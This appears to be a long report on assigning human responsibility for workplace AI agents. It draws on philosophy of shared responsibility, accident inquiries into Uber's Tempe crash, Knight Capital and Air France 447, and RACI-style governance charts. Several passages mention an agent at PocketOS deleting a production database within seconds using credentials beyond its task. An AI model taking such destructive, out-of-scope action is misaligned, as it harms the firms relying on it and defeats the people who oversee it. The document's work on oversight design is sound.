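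Young's partial reply, according to a review of *Responsibility for Justice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is that people may decide for themselves how much they can do, but others may criticise them for doing too little or for doing something useless. It is hard to see how such criticism differs from mild blame. Nussbaum seems to be right about this, and Young can concede the point without giving up much. Her practical argument supports leaving blame out of the first conversation, when the aim is to get several parties to accept tasks, but not leaving it out for good. A host that agreed to offer narrower tokens by March and has not done so by June is at fault in the ordinary way.

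### Whether the model guides anyone in particular

Young also anticipated the objection that her model seems to make nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. She replies that feeling overwhelmed by the demands does not prove them wrong, and she offers the list of parameters as a second response. But she also writes that transforming institutions "is everyone's task and no one's in particular", which is exactly what worries her critics.

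*Reconceiving Responsibility* (Godoy 2013), an otherwise admiring review, finds that the model begins to fail in practice because it is unclear who decides whether an injustice exists, or who is privileged. Godoy also warns against helpers who act without consulting the people they mean to help. In the 1990s, a ban on child labour in farms and textile factories, backed by the International Labour Organization, left many children without an income overnight and pushed some into sex work or more dangerous workplaces. The same caution applies to agents on a smaller scale. A host that suddenly withdrew all its broad tokens might break backup scripts its customers depend on.

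Other critics doubt that contribution is the right test. *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* argues that taking part in a process is neither necessary nor sufficient for a responsibility to change it. Its counterexample is child prostitution, which people outside the trade surely have some responsibility to help end. A security researcher who finds that a popular type of token can erase backups is in a similar position, since they may never have used the host but are the only person who can warn its customers.

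The philosopher Robin Zheng offers a different way to settle who should do what, which Lin and Chen set beside Young's parameters. In Zheng's role-ideal model, people find their part in changing a structure by thinking about the roles they already have, for example as teachers, parents, employees or citizens. A role comes with customary expectations, but the person in it also has an ideal of how to do it well, and can push against the custom. Social structures exist only because people perform their roles in the usual way, so many people performing them differently can change the structure.

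This gives more definite guidance than assigning the duty to "everyone". The engineer who designs a host's API can ask whether a good designer would let one command destroy both data and backups. A buyer at the customer's firm can ask for tokens with narrow permissions before signing. A support worker who keeps seeing the same complaint can take it to the product team instead of just closing each ticket. Each can start without working out how much power or privilege they have compared with others.

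Zheng's approach also improves on Goodin's idea of task-responsibility, at least for the problem that troubled Young. Retail staff who do only what their contracts require may keep a bad system going, whereas the ideal of a role can include objecting to the contract. But two conscientious employees may have incompatible ideals, and someone who stretches a role too far may lack the authority to act or may lose the job. Somebody also has to create a role where none exists, as the IBM employee found. An organisation would do best to use Zheng's model to find tasks, which managers then have to approve and protect.

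### Applications to AI

Existing applications of Young's model to AI concern bias and labour, so they support its use for agents only by analogy. Lin and Chen apply it to biased AI systems in health care. Researchers tend to build systems for conditions that attract funding and for which hospitals hold digital records. In the United States, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, gets 3.4 times as much funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, a disease of similar severity that mostly affects Black people. Engineers who build a system with the funding and records available may do nothing wrong and still widen the gap. Because better algorithms alone cannot correct this, Lin and Chen hold almost everyone involved responsible, from technology executives and governments to ordinary users.

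One of Lin and Chen's examples suggests that individual teams can still do a lot. Pierson and colleagues (2021) wanted to know why underserved patients report more knee pain than doctors' readings of their X-rays would predict. They trained a system on X-rays from a diverse group of patients to predict the patients' own pain scores instead of doctors' diagnoses. Its predictions explained much more of the difference in pain than the doctors' readings did. The team could choose what the system was trained to predict, but teams usually can't get diverse data on their own, and Lin and Chen say that this takes effort by institutions.

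Lin and Chen end with nine recommendations arranged by stage of development, such as checking before deployment that a system suits the population it will serve. The list does not assign these actions to anyone, though the accompanying discussion names some responsible parties, such as lawmakers to enforce evaluations and developers to carry them out. A hospital that adopted the list would have to decide who is responsible for each action, which supports the criticism that the model does not specify what particular people should do.

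In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) focuses on the people whose work AI depends on. Drawing on fieldwork by Muldoon, Graham and Cant, she compares workers who label training data in East Africa and South-East Asia with Young's garment workers. Both groups have short contracts, very long hours and pay at or below subsistence. She finds AI harder to reform than fashion because people can buy fewer clothes but can hardly avoid AI, and because the largest AI companies influence the public debate in which opponents would have to organise. Still, she argues that the duty to resist injustice does not depend mainly on the chance of success.

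Buddeberg combines Young with the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that people who can discuss problems together have a "co-responsibility" that comes before any assigned task. It includes discovering problems, bringing them into discussion and making sure that somebody is assigned to solve them. She has public debate in mind, but this last duty is useful inside a company too. An accountant who notices that an agent can see the payroll password may have neither the skill nor the authority to fix the problem, but under Apel's principle the accountant should still make sure that somebody is assigned to fix it.

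### The power to rule out an outcome

Young and Zheng say little about how to tell whether a duty needs several parties. Researchers who study groups of interacting people and machines have a more exact approach. In *Responsibility Research for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2021) describe prospective responsibility in terms of what people or machines can do about situations that have not yet arisen. They want models precise enough for software to reason with, but the paper sets out a research agenda rather than a finished method.

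One way to make the idea precise is to assign prospective responsibility to the smallest group that can preclude an outcome. A group can preclude an outcome if its members have some joint choice of actions that guarantees the outcome will not happen, whatever anyone outside the group does. "Smallest" means that the group would lose this power if any member dropped out.

This test is stricter than van de Poel and Sand's, which requires only a process that works under normal circumstances. The strictness suits AI agents because an agent counts as one of the outsiders, so the guarantee has to hold even if the agent sends the worst command its credentials allow.

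In a simplified version of the token problem, a host stores the only copy of a customer's data, and the customer has to give its agent either a broad token, which can delete the data, or a limited one, which cannot. The host can offer limited tokens but has to keep broad ones available for customers who need them. The last row of the table adds the option for the host to hold every deletion until a person at the customer's firm has confirmed it through a separate channel.

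| What the host does | What the customer does | Can the agent destroy the data for good? |
|---|---|---|
| Offers only broad tokens | Gives the agent a broad token, having no choice | Yes |
| Offers limited tokens as well | Still gives the agent a broad token | Yes |
| Offers limited tokens as well | Gives the agent only a limited token | No |
| Holds every deletion until a person confirms it | Gives the agent either kind | No |

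Without the option in the last row, the host and the customer can rule out permanent loss only together, because the customer may ignore the limited tokens and the host may not offer any. Each party's task is useless unless the other does its part, so neither meets its responsibility just by doing its own half. The host also has to find out whether customers use the limited tokens, and the customer has to ask for them if they are missing.

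Once the host can hold all deletions, it can rule out the loss on its own. The host and customer could still prevent it together, but they are no longer the smallest group that can, so the responsibility falls on the host alone. However, a delay that expires after 48 hours, like Railway's, saves the data only if somebody notices the deletion and reverses it in time. That usually requires the customer, so the responsibility returns to both of them.

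The result also depends on which options people count. If the customer can keep its own backup where the agent cannot reach it, the customer alone can also rule out the loss. The host and the customer are then each a smallest group, and choosing between them requires grounds beyond the definition, such as Miller's connections or the cost of each precaution. Cost is often a reason to choose the host, since one change to its system protects every customer, including those who have never thought about tokens.

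A customer should keep taking precautions even after it has dropped out of the smallest group able to give a guarantee, because a prudent organisation will want more than the minimum protection. Yazdanpanah and colleagues imagine a system of three software agents in which only one can update a certain value. If that agent fails, no one can correct the problem, so the system is more resilient if at least two agents have some responsibility for the update. Likewise, if a host's confirmation step has a bug, a customer that uses limited tokens will still have its data.

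Across the whole industry, the smallest group that could ensure agents never destroy a company's data is very large, because no host controls the others. Even if every host but one held deletions for confirmation, the last host's customers would still be at risk, so a complete guarantee isn't achievable in practice. Young asks only that the parties join with others to make the harm less common, starting with those able to make the most difference.

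## Learning from automation accidents why assignments fail

Dividing a duty sensibly between companies achieves little if one of them assigns its share to someone who cannot carry it out. Investigators have documented this failure far more thoroughly in older automation than in AI agents. People were in charge of a self-driving test car, a share-trading program and an airliner's autopilot when each failed, and official inquiries later reconstructed what those people could see, how long they had to act and what they did.

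### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo driven by an experimental system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added, with one human operator behind the wheel. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates American transport accidents to prevent more of them, and does not assign legal fault.

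Uber's procedures made the operator responsible for watching both the road and the system. She had to keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system kept switching her classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path.

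| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that the "vehicle" will stay in the next lane | Looking down; an attentive driver could now have seen Herzberg |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
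| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
| 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Begins to steer |

Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The pause was also meant to let the operator take control, but the system did not alert her when it began. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash altogether. Otherwise, it slowed the car gently and relied on the operator.

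Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its standard system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time. The operator was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads, including 23 times in the last three minutes. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

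Until the previous autumn, a second employee had sat beside the driver and recorded events on a laptop. Uber removed this employee after a new tablet made recording simpler, and could then run more cars. GM's Cruise still used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB found that the change gave the driver more to do, because she had to look away from the road to use the tablet. It also found that the change removed someone who might have spotted a hazard or reminded her to pay attention.

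Uber could have found out that its operators were distracted. Cameras filmed them, and between April 2017 and February 2018 managers who checked recordings caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. They dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. But they seldom checked unless someone had reported a problem, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of this operator. The group had no safety department. Its head of operations was also its safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

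The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision and lack of measures against inattention contributed to the crash, as did Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Only the operator faced criminal charges. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

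When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. A new camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second pause, and let its own system brake hard even when this could only make a collision less severe. It also set up a separate safety department and tested at no more than 25 mph.

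### Knight Capital's 45 minutes of trading

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares that nobody had asked for, for about 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than $460 million. These facts come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets.

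Formal responsibility reached Knight's chief executive. A federal rule required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, and required the chief executive to certify each year that the controls complied. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, relying partly on statements from eight senior employees, but missed a drafting error that limited it to certifying that Knight had "processes" to comply. More seriously, Knight had never considered in its reviews what would happen if its order router malfunctioned.

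The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 engineers moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once it had bought or sold enough, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the setting that had switched the old function on. A technician then copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed one. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the missed server.

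On 1 August the reused setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Because its counter was gone, the function kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. It generated millions of orders from 212 customer orders, which led to four million trades in 154 stocks.

Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a very large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not display that limit, lagged when trading was heavy, and could not block orders. The account also collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the trades were coming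 from.

Knight's staff had far longer to act than the Uber operator, but they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. They looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had controls that automatically shut down some of one trading group's strategies when losses passed a limit, but it had nothing similar for the router.

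The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. It also criticised Knight's response to an earlier mistake in October 2011, when a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices based on leftover test data. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send bad orders.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million and to have an independent consultant review its software development, risk controls and incident procedures. It neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. The order was against the firm alone and did not name the technician.

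### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, describes the sequence of events. The captain, who was in command of the flight, left the cockpit at about 2:02 a.m., leaving two copilots at the controls. Eight minutes later, the airspeed readings became unreliable, probably because ice crystals had blocked the speed probes, and the autopilot disconnected.

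The flight computers also switched to a mode without their usual protection against stalling. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but the copilot who was flying raised it. The aircraft was in a stall by the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection. It stayed in the stall until it hit the sea, a little over four minutes after the disconnection.

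The pilots had working controls and a stall warning, but the cockpit made their situation hard to understand. Elish (2019) points out in *Moral Crumple Zones* that neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, so at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the angle of attack became extreme, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. If a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again.

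The BEA listed six links in the chain of events. The first was the inconsistent speed readings, and the other five were things the crew did or failed to do, such as making the wrong control inputs and not recognising the stall. The BEA then made 41 recommendations, all to aviation authorities, on matters including pilot training, flight simulators, cockpit design and arrangements for relieving the captain. Air France and Airbus also made their own changes. Air France, for example, revised its crew training.

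The pilots had died, so any punishment would fall on the companies. A Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter in 2023, prosecutors appealed, and the companies were on trial again in 2025.

### Why people supervise automation badly

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a job because they regard people as unreliable, but leave people the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. People then usually have to watch the system and take over when it fails.

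People are poor at both monitoring automation and taking over from it. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot keep watching for rare events for much more than half an hour. And if a computer was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator may have no good way to check them. Taking over requires knowing what the system has been doing and having skills that fade without practice. The operator needs these skills most when something unusual has happened, which is when the work is hardest. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need help, may require the greatest investment in training.

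Automation complacency and automation bias both describe relying too much on a machine. Automation complacency is inadequate monitoring of a system that usually works. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so a more reliable system can have a less watchful operator. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system does or recommends without adequate checking. It can lead someone to miss a problem because the system did not report it, or to follow a recommendation when other available evidence shows it is wrong. For example, an accounts clerk might pay a fraudulent invoice because an agent had marked it as genuine, even though the bank details had changed.

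The accidents fit some of these ideas better than others. Flight 447 is close to Bainbridge's description of a sudden handover. Elish notes that the two copilots had gained most of their experience in Airbus aircraft, where pilots monitor more than they fly, and that loss of manual skill is one suggested reason they did not recover from the stall. But automation bias explains little of what they did, because the automation had stopped flying the aircraft and had signalled this to them.

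In Tempe, the NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of complacency. Complacency plausibly explains why watching television felt safe after 73 uneventful trips, but it is a less convincing explanation for attention slipping away, because the streaming had started before the car reached a public road. At Knight, the problem during the incident was the lack of an effective alarm and an agreed way to respond, not too much trust in the router.

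### Testing the moral crumple zone

Elish named the moral crumple zone after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In an automated system, the crumple zone is the person who takes the blame, and it protects the machine's reputation instead. The term is more specific than "scapegoat" because the structure of the system puts the person in that position. For example, aviation authorities certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can have failed.

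Elish's examples include Flight 447, the Tempe crash and the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where early reports blamed operators whose instruments had misled them. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Press reports blamed the computer, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish suggests two reasons why the technicians escaped blame. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. The technicians also had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, except from patients who felt pain.

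She claims that the nearest operator gets the blame and that the operator had too little control to deserve it. The Tempe crash fits the first part well. Within days, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the operator were possible, and the operator was the only person convicted.

The second part is harder to defend. Elish wrote before the NTSB had finished its investigation, when it was still unclear whether the operator had been looking at her phone or at the car's tablet. The NTSB established that she was streaming a show, which she knew was against the rules, and that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. She had a clear view and a working brake, so she bears a real share of the blame. The blame was unfair because so little of it fell on the managers who had removed her colleague and left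 the camera footage unwatched.

Flight 447 supports Elish somewhat better. She shows that American news coverage focused on the pilots and mentioned only late in the story that Airbus already knew the speed probes could ice up and had begun replacing them. This aircraft still had the old ones. But the crew did turn a recoverable problem into a fatal one, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to react. She argues that the aircraft's design and years of automated flying had made it hard for them to use that information.

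Knight does not fit this pattern. The missed server was an obvious human error in a heavily publicised disaster, so the technician might have become a moral crumple zone, but the firm bore the loss and the penalty. One likely reason is that no single person was sitting at the controls. Another is that the law had already placed the duty on the broker and its chief executive. If that is right, an organisation can make moral crumple zones less likely by deciding in advance which duties belong to managers. However, three cases chosen for their fame cannot show how often the pattern occurs, and Elish does not estimate it.

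Whoever was to blame, the investigators addressed their recommendations for prevention to bodies that could change the conditions in which the next operator or pilot would work. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the Tempe crash, but addressed its recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the federal road safety agency and an association of state vehicle authorities. The BEA did much the same after Flight 447. Software companies have since modelled their blameless reviews on this kind of investigation, in which investigators look for changes and leave punishment to others.

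### What a workable assignment requires

Under Van de Poel and Sand's test, an assignment is fair when the responsible party knows a process that works and can monitor it and intervene. This test is a useful start, but it can be made more practical by using five conditions drawn from the accidents. The table applies these conditions to the people who were closest to each system.

| Condition | Uber operator | Knight's technology staff | Air France copilots |
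|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knew the rules and the route; received no useful warning | Did not know that the old code was active | Had unreliable speed readings and did not recognise the stall |
| Time | Two to four seconds, if already watching | Nearly 90 minutes from the first email, then 45 minutes of trading | About four minutes |
| Authority | Could take over at any moment | No guidance on when to disconnect | Had control of the aircraft, with the captain absent at first |
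| Skill | At least three weeks' training, including practice with jaywalkers | Could change the code; had no incident procedure to follow | Probably weakened by highly automated flying |
| A safe way to stop | The brake | None prepared | None; an aircraft cannot pause in the air |

People can receive information about a problem without knowing there is one. Knight's 97 emails reached a group of its staff in good time, but the recipients couldn't tell from them that they had to act. To work, an alert has to go to someone who expects it and make clear what has gone wrong and how urgent it is.

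The Uber column looks acceptable in almost every row even though Herzberg died, because the two to four seconds apply only to an operator who is already looking at the road. An operator who relied on the system's alert had a fifth of a second. An organisation deciding whether someone has time to intervene should therefore count from the moment a person with ordinary lapses of attention would notice the problem. If that leaves too little time, the organisation has to slow the system down or add an automatic safeguard, because further training will not help.

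Authority has to include permission to stop the system on incomplete evidence. Seven of Knight's eight servers were handling customers' orders correctly when the market opened, so disconnecting the router would have interrupted legitimate business. A technician who did that without clear guidance would have taken a considerable personal risk. A written rule, such as one requiring the router to be disconnected whenever an account exceeds its limit, moves that risk from the technician to the firm.

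Skill includes recognising a failure as well as dealing with it, and both need practice. A safe way to stop is an action that people already know will not make things worse. Knight multiplied its bad orders by returning to the previous version of its program, a step that often seems safe. Some systems, such as the aircraft on Flight 447, have no safe way to stop, so the other four conditions have to be much stronger for them.

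The same conditions apply to managers. Uber's head of operations had the role of safety manager but lacked the skills for it. Knight's chief executive had ample authority but certified controls based on reviews that had overlooked the router. An organisation that checked only whether its front-line staff could do their jobs would have missed both problems.

### How far the comparison holds for office agents

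AI agents in offices resemble these systems in three ways. They act quickly, as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS showed. A person who approves an agent's work may see hundreds of sensible proposals before a harmful one, and a record like that makes people stop checking. As agents improve, harmful proposals become rarer and probably harder to catch. Agents also hand work back when they get stuck, often to someone who has not followed what they did. An employee who takes over a half-finished transfer of customer records may not know which ones the agent has already changed.

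Of the three accidents, Knight's is the closest match for office agents. Its software did damage through a long series of ordinary transactions, each of which it had permission to make, while warnings collected in inboxes. Most people responsible for office agents are also doing other work and will learn of a problem from a message, if at all.

Unlike a crash, many office actions can be undone. A company can restore a file from a backup, correct a record or cancel a scheduled payment. It can also hold a risky action until someone has reviewed it, which a driving system cannot do with a pedestrian in the road. Offices can therefore often give people the time to intervene that the Uber operator lacked. But a delay meant for human intervention is of little use if nobody is told it has started, as happened with the pause in Uber's software. Some office actions, such as sending a confidential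 document to a customer, cannot be undone either, though they are rarely as serious as a crash.

Stopping is usually easier too. An agent that drafts contracts can sit idle for a day without putting anyone in danger. But some agents do work that cannot stop, such as answering urgent messages from patients. A company needs people ready to take over that work before it can consider it safe to switch the agent off.

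The person responsible for an office agent may have much less training than the operators in these accidents. Uber's operators had to pass written and driving tests, and airline pilots train for years, but a sales manager may acquire responsibility for an agent along with the software. Bainbridge worried that operators would lose their skills, but this manager may never have had the relevant skills. Switching an agent off takes far less skill than recovering an airliner from a stall, and a company could teach it in an afternoon. Learning what the agent's normal work looks like takes much longer, and without that knowledge the manager will not know when to switch it off.

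## Giving every kind of agent action a human owner

An employee may not realise they are expected to supervise an agent. Many organisations settle who is responsible for what with a RACI chart, a table that lists tasks down the side and people or job titles along the top. The method predates AI agents and needs some changes to cover their actions.

### How a RACI chart works

The letters in RACI stand for Responsible, Accountable, Consulted and Informed. Responsible people do the work. The Accountable person owns the outcome and has the final say. Consulted people give advice before a decision, while Informed people are only told about it. McDaniel (2026), an adviser at the research firm Gartner, dates the method to the 1950s. Among its variants, RASCI adds Support, for people who help with the work, and DACI replaces the Responsible person with a Driver, who keeps a decision moving.

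A task can have several Responsible people but should have only one Accountable person. A Temple University worksheet makes this a strict rule. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a management text that gives the Accountable person "yes or no authority" over the activity. If two people had that authority, they could give opposite answers, or each could assume the other was checking.

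These terms do not match the philosophers'. Goodin's idea of seeing to it that something happens, by checking on a process and replacing it if it fails, describes the Accountable person's job much better than the Responsible person's. In a warehouse, a forklift driver is Responsible for moving the pallets, while the shift manager, who may never touch a pallet, is Accountable for getting them onto the lorry. Cranefield and Oren surveyed several disciplines and found that academic writers also tend to use "accountability" to mean explaining oneself afterwards, but the Accountable person on a RACI chart needs authority beforehand as well.

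### Why a chart for the project is not enough

Temple University's worksheet has a column for an AI agent and nine rows for tasks such as testing the agent, training employees to use it and publishing a quarterly report. All nine are part of introducing and running the agent, and none is an action the agent takes while it works. A university could fill in every cell and still not know who must act when the agent gives 50 students the wrong enrolment deadline.

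The chart that Koch and Wellbrock (2026) propose for small and medium-sized companies in *The Integrator Advantage* has a similar gap. It names an accountable role for each of eight activities, from choosing what to automate to deciding whether to expand. In one of their examples, an agent checks invoices and may not release payments above a set amount. But the chart has no row for payments below that amount, or for recovering money sent to the wrong supplier. The chart in *HADA* (2025), for an AI system that makes loan decisions, gives the system its own column, but its rows, too, are for tasks such as setting the system's targets and approving its deployment.

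People carry out project tasks once or every few months, but an agent may act thousands of times a day, and its actions can differ greatly in their consequences. A customer service agent might look up an order, change a delivery address and close an account. A single row for "monitoring the agent" in the project chart would give all three actions the same owner and the same amount of checking. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) suggests using scenarios as rows and adjusting people's duties to the risk in each. For an agent at work, it makes sense to give each row to an action class, a group of actions with similar stakes and reversibility. The organisation still needs the project chart to assign training and testing.

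### Singapore's division of roles

Official guidance also tends to divide work by department. The best-known example for agents is Singapore's framework, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) based on a more general AI framework from 2020. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced it at Davos on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after more than 60 companies had commented.

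IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) holds that organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. It illustrates how a company might divide the work among four groups.

| Group | Members | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Key decision makers | Board members, executives, department heads | Set goals, permitted uses, limits on data access and rules for escalating problems |
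| Product teams | Product managers, designers, engineers | Specify, build, test and monitor the agent; teach people to use it |
| Cybersecurity teams | Security officers and specialists | Set minimum security measures and test the agent against attacks |
| Users | Employees who use the agent's output | Follow the rules, attend training and report problems promptly |

This is a reasonable first division, but each entry is a group, so a company still has to choose a person within it. Responsibility for repair is also hard to assign. IMDA describes cybersecurity teams as responding to incidents, but an agent can pay the wrong customer without any attack.

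A case study from the accounting firm PwC Singapore describes three agents that draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use and for making sure that people oversee the system. A risk team advises on controls, an in-house development team builds the system and manages changes to the model, and the employees who requested a draft check it before relying on it. This works for drafts because a person reads each one before it has any effect. An agent that makes payments or changes records needs a finer division of responsibility.

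### Listing and grouping the actions

A company can build the chart for an agent's actions by listing the actions, grouping them by stakes and reversibility, deciding how much the agent may do alone, naming an owner for each group, and then naming the people who can stop the agent and repair its errors.

The list should cover everything the agent is able to do, which may be far more than its job requires. IMDA calls this range the agent's "action-space" and explains that it depends on the agent's tools and the permissions attached to them. At PocketOS, a list based on the agent's task would have contained routine changes to a test environment, but the credentials within the agent's reach also allowed it to delete the production database. Some agents operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and can do almost anything that the logged-in user can. For these agents, it is easier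 to restrict the account before making the list.

The software company Dayos, whose case study appears in IMDA's framework, grouped requests to its own IT support agent by type and scored each type on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles the bottom tier, about 60% of requests, without an engineer, although a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as repairing a faulty connection between two systems, the agent proposes a solution and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

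The third question is a useful addition, because requiring approval is pointless if nobody has time to give it properly. But the boundaries between the groups are hard to draw. Dayos puts "access requests" in the bottom tier and "permission modifications" in the top one, though granting someone access usually means modifying their permissions. It also counts password resets as fully reversible. A company can reset a password again, but if the first reset let a stranger into an employee's mailbox, the second can't undo what the stranger has already read. Whether an action counts as reversible should therefore depend on its effects as well as on whether the software can undo it.

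The stakes also depend on how often an agent repeats a mistake. A mistake that costs $20 is minor on its own, but an agent that makes it 5,000 times before anyone notices has lost $100,000. For each class of action, a company should estimate the worst plausible harm from a full day of actions as well as from a single one.

### Setting the agent's autonomy

IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At the first and most cautious level, a person reviews and approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, and a person can take over at any time. At the third, the agent needs approval only at critical points, such as payments above a set amount. At the fourth, it works without approval, and people may audit its actions later. The company can set a different level for each row of the chart. For example, Tencent's coding agent can read files freely by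 default but needs permission to edit them.

*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026), from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, offers another way to choose the level. Its AI Decision Matrix classifies decisions by risk, which includes how hard they are to reverse, and by ambiguity, meaning how far the data leave room for more than one reasonable answer. The paper illustrates the matrix with One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company that had more than 50 agents in operation in early 2026.

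| Decision type | Ambiguity | Risk | Example at One NZ | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Selecting customers for a marketing campaign | AI does most of it; a human process owner watches for patterns |
| Consequential | Low | High | Upgrading a customer's plan | People set limits and handle exceptions; a human risk owner can change the AI |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Suggesting campaign ideas | People and AI define the task together; the team judges the results |
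| Strategic | High | High | Balancing demand and capacity in the network | Executives define the problem and own the results; AI analyses and recommends |

Ambiguity matters separately from stakes and reversibility. A shop's policy may clearly entitle a customer to a refund for a broken lamp but be much less clear about a dress that looked greener in the photograph. The two refunds could cost the same and be equally easy to reverse, but a mistake about the dress is harder to recognise, so checks on the agent's work are less likely to find it.

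Sebastian and colleagues also divide each decision into framing it, acting on it and learning from the outcome, and they allow a different party to handle each part. At One NZ, for example, leaders ruled that the company must never give a customer a wrong price, and this rule shaped which customer decisions it automated. Changing an agent's instructions changes how its decisions are framed, which can affect far more customers than any single action, so these changes should have their own row.

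The matrix draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. The interviews are good evidence of how senior managers describe their arrangements, but the executives may know little about how their staff supervise agents in practice. Sebastian and colleagues also do not measure whether companies that use the matrix make fewer mistakes.

### Naming who owns, stops and repairs

Before One NZ deploys an agent, it names a business owner who is accountable for the agent's results. For an agent that reconciles financial records, the owner was the chief financial officer. A finance leader who worked in the AI team developed the agent and looked after it day to day. This arrangement deals with the common problem that people senior enough to shut down an agent are usually too busy to watch it.

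*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) offers a test of whether an owner has enough authority. It uses the term "Responsibility Anchor" for a person or formal role with the authority to accept or reject the risk that remains after all precautions. A manager who can only raise concerns would fail this test. A role can pass, but the chart should also show who currently holds that role.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) likewise requires every AI agent to have a human owner who is genuinely accountable for it. IMDA is less strict and recommends tying an agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. That may be enough to trace where an agent came from, but to know who must act, a company has to follow the chain until it reaches a person.

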